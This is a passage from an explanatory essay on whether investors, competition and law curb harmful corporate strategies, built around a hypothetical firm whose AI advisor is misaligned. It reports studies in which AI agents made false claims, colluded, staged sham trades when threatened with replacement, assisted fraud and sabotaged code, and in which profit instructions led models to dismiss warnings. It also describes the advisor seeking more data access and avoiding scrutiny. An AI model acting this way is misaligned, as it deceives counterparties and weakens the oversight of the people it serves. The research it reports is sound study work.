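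Even a precise average misses whatever investors had already guessed. It also includes their response to anything else the company announced at the same time, such as its quarterly profits. And it measures only what investors believed, which may be wrong, as the research on acquisitions showed.

Investors might rationally reward an AI announcement because they expect AI to raise the company's profits, or they might be excited by the announcement itself, even if its claims are empty. If they are responding to expected profits, the reward should depend on what the company actually does and should last, on average. If they are responding to the announcement itself, they should reward empty claims too, and the reward should fade once they realise the claims are empty.

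### Gains without an announcement

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let researchers study investors' expectations without relying on what companies said about themselves. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) estimated how much of each company's work generative AI could do. A portfolio that bought shares in the companies with the most exposed workforces and bet against those with the least exposed earned 5% in the two weeks after the release. The effect was stronger among companies that held more data.

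Investors couldn't have been rewarding press releases, because the portfolio depended on the jobs people did at each company. The companies' later hiring and profits also fit the idea that AI would replace some of their labour. The result covers only one fortnight, and companies with many office workers may have gained for other reasons, but it is fairly good evidence that investors rewarded expected profit.

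### What happens when companies announce AI

Investors have responded less favourably to companies' own announcements. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) studied 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176%. The response was less negative when the company named a specific technology, worked with AI specialists or made its announcement after ChatGPT's release.

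*The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, by Kurter and Bhatti, examined 138 announcements by Britain's FTSE 100 companies from 2019 to 2023. The average effect was slightly positive but statistically insignificant, which isn't strong evidence of no effect. If these companies' shares were as volatile as Penhallow's, the average three-day return across 138 announcements would still contain noise of about 0.24%, enough to hide a real gain of 0.2%. FTSE 100 shares are usually less volatile, but probably not by enough to change this.

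Li compared what managers said on investor calls about developing AI in-house with the share of their company's jobs that involved AI. The study covers 721 American companies outside the technology industry from 2016 to mid-2024. In Li's latest results, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk raised the share price by about 0.2% over three days, while employing more AI staff had no immediate effect. Within a year, the gain from talk had turned into a loss of 1.9%. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff went with a gain of 9.3% over 12 months, though companies may hire such people when business is already going well.

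The 2025 version of Li's paper found that investors penalised AI talk when the company employed no AI staff over the following year. The penalty became statistically clear after about nine months. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, which also compares companies' talk with their efforts, found that exaggeration left shares overvalued for about nine months.

Funds specialising in AI noticed sooner. They were slightly more likely to hold companies that talked about AI, but not if those companies had no AI staff. Lenders can react too. In *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that borrowing costs in China rose by 0.125 percentage points more at companies that exaggerated their AI work than at others. On $1 billion of debt, the difference is $1.25 million a year, which few managers would notice.

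Executives may have good reason to exaggerate. Li compared companies whose chief executives gained the most from a rising share price with those whose chief executives gained the least. After ChatGPT's release, the first group increased its talk about AI much more than the second, but the two groups showed little or no difference in AI hiring. Companies also talked more about AI on calls held within a week of a planned share sale, and investors rewarded that talk roughly seven times as much as usual. Companies should be unusually dependent on investors' judgement when they need to sell shares, so it is especially harmful if investors are easily impressed then.

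The later penalty wouldn't necessarily help with a misaligned advisor, because investors marked down companies that promised a lot on AI and then did too little. Penhallow does rely on AI, so anyone who checked would find its claims true. Li also left out companies' statements about AI they had bought from others, so the study provides little evidence of how investors would respond to an advisor like Penhallow's.

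### New names and old companies

The clearest evidence that investors reward announcements comes from the dot-com boom. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that shares in companies that changed their names to internet-related ones had an abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The effect was similar regardless of how much business a company did on the internet, so it is hard to explain by expected profits.

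The gains didn't fade in the period the economists studied, so a reward for an announcement can last while investors are excited. After internet shares crashed in 2000, investors began rewarding companies for removing "dot.com" from their names, according to a follow-up study that Rau describes on his website.

Something similar happened to Allbirds, a maker of wool shoes, in April 2026. It had agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million, and then said it would provide computing power for AI. Wahba (2026), in *From wool sneakers to GPUs*, points out that it had no experience in the field. Its shares rose 582% in a single session and lost most of the gain within weeks, according to Constantin (2026), in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*. In June, when it still had no customers or data centres, it changed its name to Smartbird, and the shares jumped more than 50% before falling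 back.

Allbirds was tiny by then, and a burst of orders from small investors can easily move such a company's shares. Traders who might have bet against the stock risked the price climbing further. Investors in an $8 billion pump maker would probably be more careful.

### Layoffs and spending in 2026

Announcements of job cuts have produced some of the largest share-price gains reported at bigger companies. In February 2026 the payments company Block said it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI tools. The shares rose by more than 20% in after-hours trading. But Block also reported strong growth and raised its profit forecast that day, and its staff had more than tripled during the pandemic, so investors might have welcomed the cuts without believing that AI could do the work.

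News outlets described smaller share price rises at Meta and Oracle in March, after reports of large job cuts at both. The two companies were spending heavily on AI data centres, so their shareholders may simply have welcomed the savings. Nobody can separate these explanations using one company's share price.

Investors have also punished AI spending. On 29 January 2026 Microsoft's shares fell by about 10% after it reported record capital spending and slightly slower growth in its cloud business. A week later Amazon's shares fell by more than 5% after it forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year. But Meta's shares rose by about 10% on the day Microsoft's fell, even though Meta planned to spend nearly twice as much as in 2025. Meta's advertising revenue was growing fast, and investors seem to have decided that the company could afford the spending.

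*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found a similar pattern in an exploratory study of AI news on 24 February 2026. Trading volume rose about as much for companies selling services that AI might replace as for a comparison group. But the sharpest price falls were among the service companies, so investors were paying attention to how each company made its money.

These results suggest that investors mostly reward AI they expect to be profitable, at least once they have had several months to check. In the first few days, they also bid up shares somewhat in response to the announcement itself, and at small companies during a boom they may bid them up a great deal. At larger companies, the average initial change is a fraction of a percent, up or down. Penhallow's chief executive couldn't count on a large rise in the share price after announcing strategy B, the move onto systems that only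 the advisor can run. But she would have little reason to fear a fall, and once costs dropped, well-informed investors would have a good reason to buy.

### When the claims are false

American regulators have charged several companies and founders with lying about AI. The SEC brought its first such cases in March 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, according to the consultancy StoneTurn. Delphia had falsely claimed that it used its clients' data to train an AI that picked investments. The two firms together paid $400,000.

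| Company | Period of the claims | Charges | Time from first claim to charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | 2019 to 2023 | March 2024 | more than 4 years |
| Presto | November 2021 to May 2023 | January 2025 | 3 years and 2 months |
| Nate | 2019 to December 2022 | April 2025 | more than 5 years |

Nate was a private company with a shopping app. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the authorities allege that its founder, Albert Saniger, deceived investors for about three years. According to the charges summarised in Debevoise & Plimpton's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025), he raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed users' purchases, although contract workers in the Philippines, Romania and elsewhere did nearly all of them by hand.

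Presto shows how a listed company can mislead professional investors about AI. It sold a system for taking drive-through orders and told investors that the system eliminated human order-taking. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that workers abroad, mostly in the Philippines and India, entered every order handled by the original version of Presto's own technology. In January 2023 an executive complained internally that the AI was "doing NONE of the work".

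A month earlier, an asset manager who investigated Presto had spotted a different problem, that the company had only one commercial deployment and no patented technology. The manager told Presto to be open about this, warning that anyone who discovered it for themselves would be unlikely to invest. But the manager gave the warning privately and had no obvious reason to tell other investors.

In November 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating, Presto revealed how much of the work people were doing. An analyst who covered its shares hadn't known until then. Nasdaq suspended trading in the shares five months before the SEC brought its case. The SEC ordered Presto to stop breaking the law but, after considering its finances, didn't fine it. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

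Shareholders can also sue over false claims. Keystone, a consultancy, counts about 16 securities class actions involving AI in 2025, roughly 8% of all such suits filed in American federal courts that year.

Delphia and Presto exaggerated what their AI could do, and an investigator could compare their claims with the product. Penhallow's chief executive instead hides the AI advisor's role by presenting its recommendations as her own. The SEC would have to show that omitting the advisor misled investors about something important to them, which would be difficult while profits were rising.

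## What happens when the harmful strategy is profitable?

Competitors can punish a bad strategy without knowing anything about it, by selling better or cheaper pumps until Penhallow changes course or closes.

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) is a classic account of this process. Alchian argued that managers can't know in advance which decision will earn the most, so economists shouldn't assume they maximise profit. Companies try different things, and only the profitable ones survive. He compared companies to travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, although none of them knew it had petrol.

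The reasons behind a decision play no part in this. Competition would therefore favour a company whose misaligned advisor happened to make money.

### How quickly badly run companies lose out

Companies in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which they wouldn't if competition worked fast. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that an American factory at the 90th percentile of productivity makes on average 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th percentile of the same industry, using the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio is more than five. Some of the gap is probably measurement error, because better machines or more skilled staff don't always show up in the data.

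Productivity gaps also last, with 60% to 80% of a producer's lead or lag typically remaining a year later. At 70%, a factory that is 30% behind this year will still be about 15% behind in two years. More productive businesses are more likely to survive in almost every country and industry economists have studied, but many unproductive ones are still open at any given time.

Management differs just as widely. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as setting targets and tracking performance. Higher-scoring companies were more productive and more likely to survive. Bad management was more common where competition was weak.

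Giroud and Mueller (2010) found stronger evidence that competition acts as a check in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* They studied US state laws from the 1980s and early 1990s that made hostile takeovers harder, which gave managers more freedom to relax. Performance fell significantly at companies with little competition, but not at companies in competitive industries. Strong competition can apparently make up for weak shareholders, at least when the problem is managers who let costs rise.

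Competition would do much less to correct strategy A, the overpriced software acquisition. The $400 million that Penhallow wastes goes to the software company's owners and doesn't make Penhallow's pumps more expensive to build. Rivals gain an advantage only if the purchase leaves Penhallow too short of money to invest in its products.

Competition could spread strategy B, the move onto systems that only the advisor can run. Suppose every pump maker spends $900 to make a pump and sells it for $1,000. Strategy B cuts Penhallow's cost to $850, so Penhallow lowers its price to $940 and wins customers. A cautious rival that keeps its old systems and experienced buyers earns only $40 a pump if it matches that price, instead of $100. Its directors will be tempted to copy Penhallow, perhaps with the same advisor. Any losses Penhallow later suffers may come too late to save the cautious rival.

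### When a harmful act pays

Competition removes conduct that loses money. Whether harmful conduct loses money depends largely on the law, and economists usually analyse this with a calculation that Gary Becker made famous in 1968. Let *G* be the company's gain from a harmful act, *p* the probability that someone detects and punishes it, and *L* the total penalty, including fines, damages and lost business. The act pays if

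*G* > *pL*.

Suppose Penhallow could gain $100 million by ignoring a safety rule, with a 20% chance of getting caught and a penalty of $400 million. The expected penalty is 0.2 × $400 million, or $80 million, so Penhallow would come out $20 million ahead on average, even though the penalty is four times the gain.

To deter the act, the penalty must be greater than *G*/*p*. If the chance of detection is one in three, as Dyck and his co-authors estimated for corporate fraud, the penalty must exceed three times the gain, or $300 million in this example. If the chance is 1%, the penalty must exceed $10 billion. That is more than Penhallow is worth, so it could not pay a penalty large enough to deter the act.

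The formula assumes that the company cares only about average outcomes and pays the penalty immediately. A cautious company might avoid a gamble that is profitable on average, and an executive who could go to prison has more than the company's profits to consider. The formula also leaves out harm to other people, which affects the company's decision only if courts, regulators or customers take it into account when they impose *L*.

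### DuPont's decision to keep polluting

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) applies this calculation to a real decision. From 1951 to 2013, a DuPont plant in West Virginia released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon. PFOA doesn't break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. DuPont knew this by 1984, when it found PFOA in local tap water.

In May 1984 DuPont's executives considered three options: stop using PFOA, keep using it but cut the emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but they carried on, and the company more than doubled production.

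According to a company memo, an incinerator would cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales value that total cost at about $19 million in 1984 terms. They estimate that the pollution did at least $369 million of harm to the health of 70,000 people nearby, counting only six diseases and leaving out all environmental damage.

DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and medical costs, mostly in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount these payments at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984, which makes them worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision. The largest, a $670 million settlement in 2017, was worth about $31 million. DuPont could either spend $19 million for certain or pollute and risk losing $100 million. Polluting was better for its shareholders if the chance of getting caught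 was below 19%.

No document records what chance the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think it was probably below 19%, because companies rarely reported such dangers at the time. In 1991, when the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties for late reports, it received 11,000 of them, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

They also point out that DuPont's opponents were lucky in four ways. The lawyer who took the case normally defended chemical companies, so he knew where to look. DuPont's staff had written frank emails without realising that the company's servers stored them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The lawyers used settlement money to pay residents for blood tests, which led to a study linking PFOA to six diseases. If each of these events independently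 had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

But 6% is only the chance of catching DuPont in this way. Another lawyer or scientist might have exposed it differently, so the overall chance was higher. Counting any damage to DuPont's reputation would also lower the 19% threshold. In a 2017 working paper, Shapira and Zingales called the polluting "a rational decision". In the published version, they wrote that it may well have been the best choice for shareholders, a more cautious claim that fits the evidence better.

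The outside checks mostly failed because they depended on DuPont for information. The law left older chemicals such as PFOA unregulated unless there was evidence of a substantial risk, and the companies held most of that evidence. By the time the story came out, the executives of the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press.

DuPont's executives made their decision without AI, but an advisor told to maximise shareholder value could have recommended the same thing. The executives at least heard that their doctors and lawyers objected. But the memo on the meeting left out key details about PFOA and recorded a consensus that it posed no health hazard at low levels. If an AI advisor writes such memos, how it handles warnings matters a great deal.

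### What a profit instruction does to warnings

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested this with eight models from different suppliers. Each model worked for a fictional maker of cleaning products and reported to its finance chief and board. Each model read one document containing a possible warning, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters. In every document, one of the company's experts offered a reassuring explanation.

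Some prompts also included a short paragraph that made profit the model's primary objective. It didn't tell the model to play down risks, and it warned against both missing serious problems and raising false alarms. Of the 3,600 trials, a third omitted the paragraph, a third included it, and a third used a version that spelled out the costs of both kinds of mistake.

The profit paragraph made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the reassurance and drop the matter. They recommended telling the board in 60.5% of trials, down from 74.4%. The version that spelled out the costs had a slightly smaller effect. The models still identified the risk in more than 99% of trials, but they rated the same facts as less severe and more often used profit as a reason to dismiss the risk.

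In a follow-up with four models, a bare profit objective raised dismissals by 8.3 points, and an instruction to use sound business judgement raised them by 7.2. In another follow-up, which covered five industries, the largest increase was 20 points, in advice on mergers and acquisitions, the kind of advice behind strategy A.

Instructing the models to put safety first changed almost nothing. The paper argues that models that were merely following instructions would have become more cautious, and concludes that the profit effect is a real failure of alignment. A simpler explanation is that the safety instruction may have added nothing new, because the company's policies already told the models to report safety problems.

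The study has other limits. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 barely changed, while o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini moved by more than 15 points. All eight models were well behind the best available by late 2026, and in a small extra test the effect on o4-mini nearly disappeared when it reasoned for longer. The warnings were also deliberately borderline, because every model reported obvious dangers whatever its instructions. A sensible human reviewer could have reported or dismissed them, so the extra dismissals weren't necessarily mistakes. Dismissing a borderline warning can still matter, because a board can't investigate a warning it doesn't receive. DuPont's early evidence on PFOA was also uncertain.

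### AI agents that run simulated businesses

So's models only read documents. Researchers have also let AI agents run whole companies in simulations to see what the agents do for money. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes one such test, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, setting prices, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers. In a competitive version, several agents run rival businesses at the same location.

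*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails that agents sent one another in 20 runs of the competitive version. The agents' instructions told them to run their businesses profitably and didn't mention honesty. The researchers' classifier flagged 12.6% of the emails for false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, and every run had at least one flagged email. About two-thirds of the flagged emails contained false claims, and about a fifth involved collusion.

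Many of the false claims may have been errors. The researchers could read a summary of the agent's reasoning for 218 flagged emails, and it confirmed bad intent in only 33, mostly cases of collusion. But the 137 false claims about payments look less innocent, because agents could have checked all of them in their bank records and, in 73% of cases, had looked at those records within the previous simulated day.

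Bad conduct also seemed to spread. An agent's odds of sending a flagged email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it one. Low stock was also associated with more flagged emails, though that result was weaker when other models classified the emails.

Tests of individual models suggest that bad conduct can be profitable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs, which built the test, found in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse. Price coordination can also be profitable. In an experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*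 (2026), pricing agents charged an average of $1.55 when told to maximise profit, and $1.47 when also told to avoid collusion.

Yet Li and colleagues found no link across 13 models between how much money a model made and how often it sent flagged emails. So a model can earn well without cheating, at least in a simulated vending business.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models under more pressure. Six agents ran the farmers, roasters and shops in a simulated coffee trade. The researchers saw no misconduct when the agents were only trying to maximise profit. They then told the agents running the two rival roasters that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 of revenue in 30 days.

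OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running one coffee roaster, proposed a sham trade. Each roaster would sell the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, so both could record $30,000 of revenue. Such trades went ahead in all three runs with another copy of GPT-6 Astra as the rival, all three with Kimi K3.1 Pro and two of three with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time. It had also earned the most in the ordinary version of the test.

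Sonnet's refusals show that another company can sometimes act as a check, because some schemes need a partner, but none of Penhallow's three strategies needs a rival's cooperation. The simulated agents made their own decisions in a game with no police or courts, while an AI advisor has to persuade an executive who could go to prison. The simulations are therefore better evidence of what models will do under a profit target than of how often a real company would follow their advice.

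### Serving profit and hiding behind it

Most of these agents were pursuing the goal their instructions gave them. *When AI Follows the Rules but Misses the Point*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the finance professor Wei Jiang, describes an AI that was supposed to design a railway with as few collisions as possible and proposed stopping all the trains. An AI that serves profit too well fails in the same way, because its objective leaves out much of what its users care about.

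Penhallow's advisor poses a different problem, because it aims to widen its own role and avoid scrutiny, and it uses profit as an argument. Experiments have produced conduct that could fit either description. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies that include models assisting fraud and models sabotaging code. Helping with fraud might be excessive obedience, but sabotage is harder to explain that way.

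The two kinds of advisor would often recommend the same thing, and strategy B suits both. Their recommendations would differ when profit and the hidden aim conflict, or when profit doesn't settle the choice. Suppose Penhallow's chief executive asked about pairs of equally profitable plans, where one plan in each pair gave the advisor less access to company data. An advisor that cared only about profit would have no consistent preference, while Penhallow's would keep finding reasons to choose the plan with more access.

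Penalties would also affect the two kinds of advisor differently. If the expected penalty for a plan rose above the gain, the first kind would drop it. The second might look for a new justification or a way to make detection less likely. Outsiders can't run either test because they have no access to the advisor.

Competition limits how much the second kind can take, since a company that gives up too much profit will eventually fail. But Syverson's figures suggest this limit is loose. If a business can survive for years while producing far less than its best rivals from the same inputs, an advisor could waste quite a lot before competition stopped it.

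### Making harm unprofitable

Economists would reply that liability, taxes and regulation exist to make harmful conduct unprofitable, and that when they work, competition starts to punish that conduct. If DuPont had paid a tax equal to the harm from its emissions, at least $369 million, it would have had a strong financial reason to spend $19 million on an incinerator. An advisor devoted to profit would then have recommended the incinerator, and might have calculated its value faster than a human could.

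CoffeeBench provides some support for this. When it gave both roasters a profit target instead of a revenue target, sham trades occurred in 6 of 12 runs. An accounting rule that wrote down overpriced stock at the end of the run removed most of the gain, and sham trades then occurred in 1 of 12 runs. In a separate test, adding one sentence that warned of an audit or banned fraud stopped the inflated trades. This is encouraging because real companies face both audits and laws against fraud.

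But under the new accounting rule, two copies of GPT-6 Astra found another way to raise their reported profits. Near the end of the run, they stopped selling their best coffee to shops and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed. A clever advisor will respond to what the rules reward, even if the people who wrote them wanted something else.

Rules also depend on someone outside the company knowing about the harm. If DuPont's executives had put the chance of getting caught at 10%, a penalty paid in 2017 would have needed to exceed $4 billion to deter them. Shapira and Zingales warn that higher penalties alone could make matters worse by giving companies more reason to hide evidence. They would rather reward employees who report pollution, much as American law already rewards those who report fraud against the government. They also want courts to change how they add interest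 to damages, so that companies gain less from delay.

Legal systems vary in how well they do this, and experts disagree about the overall result. In a 2022 survey that Shapira and Zingales cite, 47% of leading financial economists said maximising profit doesn't create significant externalities, while 30% said it does.

Jiang notes that many offences, including fraud and market manipulation, require proof of intent or recklessness, which is hard to establish when an AI system found the scheme and its users didn't understand it. She describes a shift towards holding companies responsible for the harm itself, as product liability law sometimes does. That shift would give Penhallow's chief executive a reason to check the advisor's recommendations even when she suspected nothing.

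Liability works best when a victim can point to an injury. In strategy B, no one is poisoned or defrauded, and the main harm is that Penhallow can no longer manage without its advisor. Regulators can address that dependence directly. The European Union, for example, requires banks and insurers to have plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical functions. Penhallow makes pumps, so that rule doesn't cover it, and keeping such a plan ready would raise a rival's costs.

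## Can investors price harms that arrive many years later?

Some harmful strategies eventually cost the company a great deal, but only after most of today's shareholders have sold and the executives who chose those strategies have left. Even shareholders who plan to sell soon have a reason to care, because a buyer who expects a large loss will pay less for their shares. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* makes the same point about gains: even traders with very short holding periods can profit from a long-term investment, because they don't have to wait for it to pay off. So if investors knew about a distant harm, today's share price would be lower, though perhaps not by much.

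### What a distant loss is worth today

Money invested at 8% a year grows about tenfold in 30 years. An investor who expects that return will treat a $10 billion loss 30 years from now like a loss of about $1 billion today. In general, a loss *L* that arrives after *T* years has a present value of *L*/(1 + *r*)^*T*, where *r* is the yearly return.

Suppose one of Penhallow's strategies will do $10 billion of damage that comes to light in 30 years. These numbers and the others in this table are invented.

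| Assumption added at each step | Cost to shareholders today |
|---|---|
| Penhallow pays $10 billion in 30 years | $994 million |
| There is a 20% chance that anyone traces the damage to Penhallow | $199 million |
| Penhallow is worth only $4 billion by then, so its shareholders can't lose more than that | $80 million |
| There is a 50% chance that Penhallow has already closed | $40 million |

A plan that saved Penhallow $10 million a year for five years would also be worth about $40 million. Shareholders who knew all these numbers would be indifferent between rejecting the plan and accepting it with its $10 billion of damage.

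The third step comes from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose the value of their shares but don't have to pay the company's debts. If the company goes bankrupt, its victims share whatever is left with its other creditors. The asbestos producer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and since 1995 the trust that compensates its victims has paid them 10% or less of the value of their claims.

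The result depends heavily on the 8% discount rate. Investors demand that kind of return for the risk of owning shares, but a lower rate arguably suits a liability that doesn't rise and fall with the stock market. At 4%, the final figure would be about $123 million, which is still only 1.5% of Penhallow's value and too little to stand out from ordinary movements in its share price.

### Why managers borrow from the future

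Executives may care even less about distant losses than shareholders do. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that executives can sacrifice future profits to raise today's share price even when investors know they are doing it.

In the model, part of a company's profit is lasting and part is due to luck, and nobody can tell the two apart. Investors therefore use this year's profit to estimate future profits. A manager can raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on customer service. Investors can't detect this, because the saving looks the same as greater efficiency.

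Suppose Penhallow's chief executive adds $1 a share to this year's profit, which the company pays out as a dividend. Investors give this year's profit a weight *a* in their forecasts, so they expect an extra *a* dollars a share every year from now on, and the share price rises by *a*/*r*. If she sells a fraction *q* of her shares this year, she gains 1 + *qa*/*r* dollars per share.

Next year's profit falls by *k* dollars, which she feels only on the shares she has kept. In today's money, this costs her (1 − *q*)*k*/(1 + *r*). She keeps borrowing from the future until the cost equals the gain, which happens when

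*k* = (1 + *r*)(1 + *qa*/*r*)/(1 − *q*).

If she sells no shares and the rate is 8%, *k* is 1.08, so she turns down only investments that would earn less than 8%, as shareholders would want. But if she sells 10% of her shares and *a* is 0.2, *k* rises to 1.5. She would then turn down an investment that returned 40% within a year.

In equilibrium, investors know that the manager inflates profits and subtract the expected boost from the reported figure, so she gains nothing by it. But she can't stop, because if she reported an honest profit, investors would still subtract the boost and conclude that the business was doing badly. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers didn't inflate profits and investors didn't expect them to, but each manager would then have a reason to cheat.

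The fraction *q* can come from more than planned sales. A takeover would also force the chief executive to sell her shares at the market price, and a company that needs to issue new shares has a similar reason to care about today's price. The pressures meant to discipline managers can therefore make them more short-sighted. Economists such as Michael Jensen thought these pressures mainly stop managers from wasting money. Stein accepts that they can do both.

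In the model, the cost arrives after one year, while the chief executive still owns most of her shares. If it arrived after she had sold them all, she would bear none of it unless investors had anticipated it before she sold. Strategy B, the move onto systems that only the advisor can run, could have this kind of delayed cost, because losing experienced staff raises profits in the short term.

### How common is short-termism?

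In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, and 78% said they would give up some economic value for smoother profits. If their company were about to miss a profit target, 80% said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that meant sacrificing a little value. Only 8% would change accounting assumptions. One executive said that auditors can question a company's accounting but can't easily challenge its ordinary business decisions.

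The researchers also asked the executives about a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%. On average, the executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' profit forecast, and at 59% if the project would make it fall just short.

Only about one in ten of the people approached responded, and the survey took place soon after the Enron scandal, when changing the accounts looked especially risky. The executives described their sacrifices as small or moderate. Many thought these did less harm than missing a target, which could cause turmoil in the company's share price.

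*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared 2,595 listed American companies with 1,476 private ones of similar size in the same industries, using data from 2001 to 2011. The private companies invested 6.8% of their assets a year, compared with 3.7% for the listed ones, and responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities, measured by sales growth. The difference in responsiveness was largest where share prices reacted most to profit news and disappeared where they didn't react at all, as Stein's model would predict.

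But the data didn't include research spending, and the matched listed companies were mostly small. The largest tenth of listed companies responded to opportunities more strongly than the private companies did. Penhallow, at $8 billion, might well be in that group.

Other economists doubt that short-termism does much damage overall. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), Steven Kaplan pointed out that critics had been making this complaint for decades. If they were right, American profits should have suffered, but they were close to record levels. Venture capital funds should also have earned exceptional returns from the long-term projects that listed companies neglected, but in recent decades they mostly hadn't. The law professor Mark Roe argued in *Missing the Target* (2022) that American research spending had kept growing. Investment in buildings and equipment had weakened,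 but it had also weakened in countries where the stock market has less influence.

Investors also pay high prices for companies whose profits are years away, as they did for Amazon and Tesla. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), an American research group, adds that listed technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centres while reporting to investors every quarter.

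Stein had already answered part of this argument in 1989. A start-up's current profit is a poor guide to its future, so investors give it little weight and managers have little reason to inflate it. Managers of a mature pump maker are under much more pressure to inflate theirs. Investors can also see a data centre, whereas Stein's model is about investments they can't see.

Kaplan's and Roe's evidence makes it hard to believe that short-termism is ruining American companies in general, but it is less informative about distant harms. Companies advertise distant profits and usually keep quiet about distant losses. Limited liability also lets shareholders keep all of a distant gain while bearing only part of a distant loss. Investors could therefore value Amazon's future profits quite well and still miss the damage Penhallow will do in 30 years.

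### Boeing's 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 airliner. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but chose the faster and cheaper option of putting larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, and the American regulator agreed that Boeing could leave it out of the pilots' manual.

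| Date | Event | Boeing's share price |
|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | The board approves the new 737 | about $65 |
| July 2015 | Dennis Muilenburg replaces James McNerney as chief executive | about $140 |
| May 2017 | Boeing delivers the first 737 MAX | about $185 |
| 29 October 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes, killing 189 people | about $360 just before |
| 1 March 2019 | The shares close at a record high | about $440 |
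| 10 March 2019 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people | about $375 two trading days later |
| 23 December 2019 | Boeing announces Muilenburg's departure | about $340 |

In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, and Boeing's direct costs eventually reached about $20 billion. By then McNerney, who ran the company when it chose the design, had been gone for years. Shareholders who bought in August 2011 and sold in early March 2019 made more than six times their money. Boeing had also spent about $43 billion buying back shares since 2013, and the shareholders who sold to it kept that money.

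Discounting explains little of this. At a discount rate of 8%, a $20 billion loss eight years away has a present value of about $11 billion, more than a fifth of Boeing's value in 2011. Investors who had foreseen the loss would have cared a great deal. But they couldn't have foreseen it from the decision to re-engine the 737, which needn't have led to any crashes. The fatal choices were about details of the software that investors didn't know about.

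Boeing told airlines about MCAS in November 2018, after the first crash, and newspapers reported it within days. Despite this public evidence of a deadly fault, Boeing's shares rose to a record less than four months later. Investors may have reasonably believed Boeing when it said the aircraft was safe.

### The proposal to end mandatory quarterly reports

Critics of short-termism often blame quarterly reporting. American companies have had to file quarterly reports since 1970, after 15 years of half-yearly ones. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting each company choose between the two (*Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). A company that chose half-yearly reporting would file one interim report a year instead of three, along with its annual report.

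The public had until 6 July to comment on the proposed rule, and *10-Q reform critics are misunderstanding proposal, says SEC chair Paul Atkins* (Governance Intelligence, 2026) reports more than 200,000 letters. Atkins replied to critics that the rule would give companies a choice and wouldn't abolish quarterly reports. The rule was still a proposal in late November, when four Wharton professors argued in *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) that the commission had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

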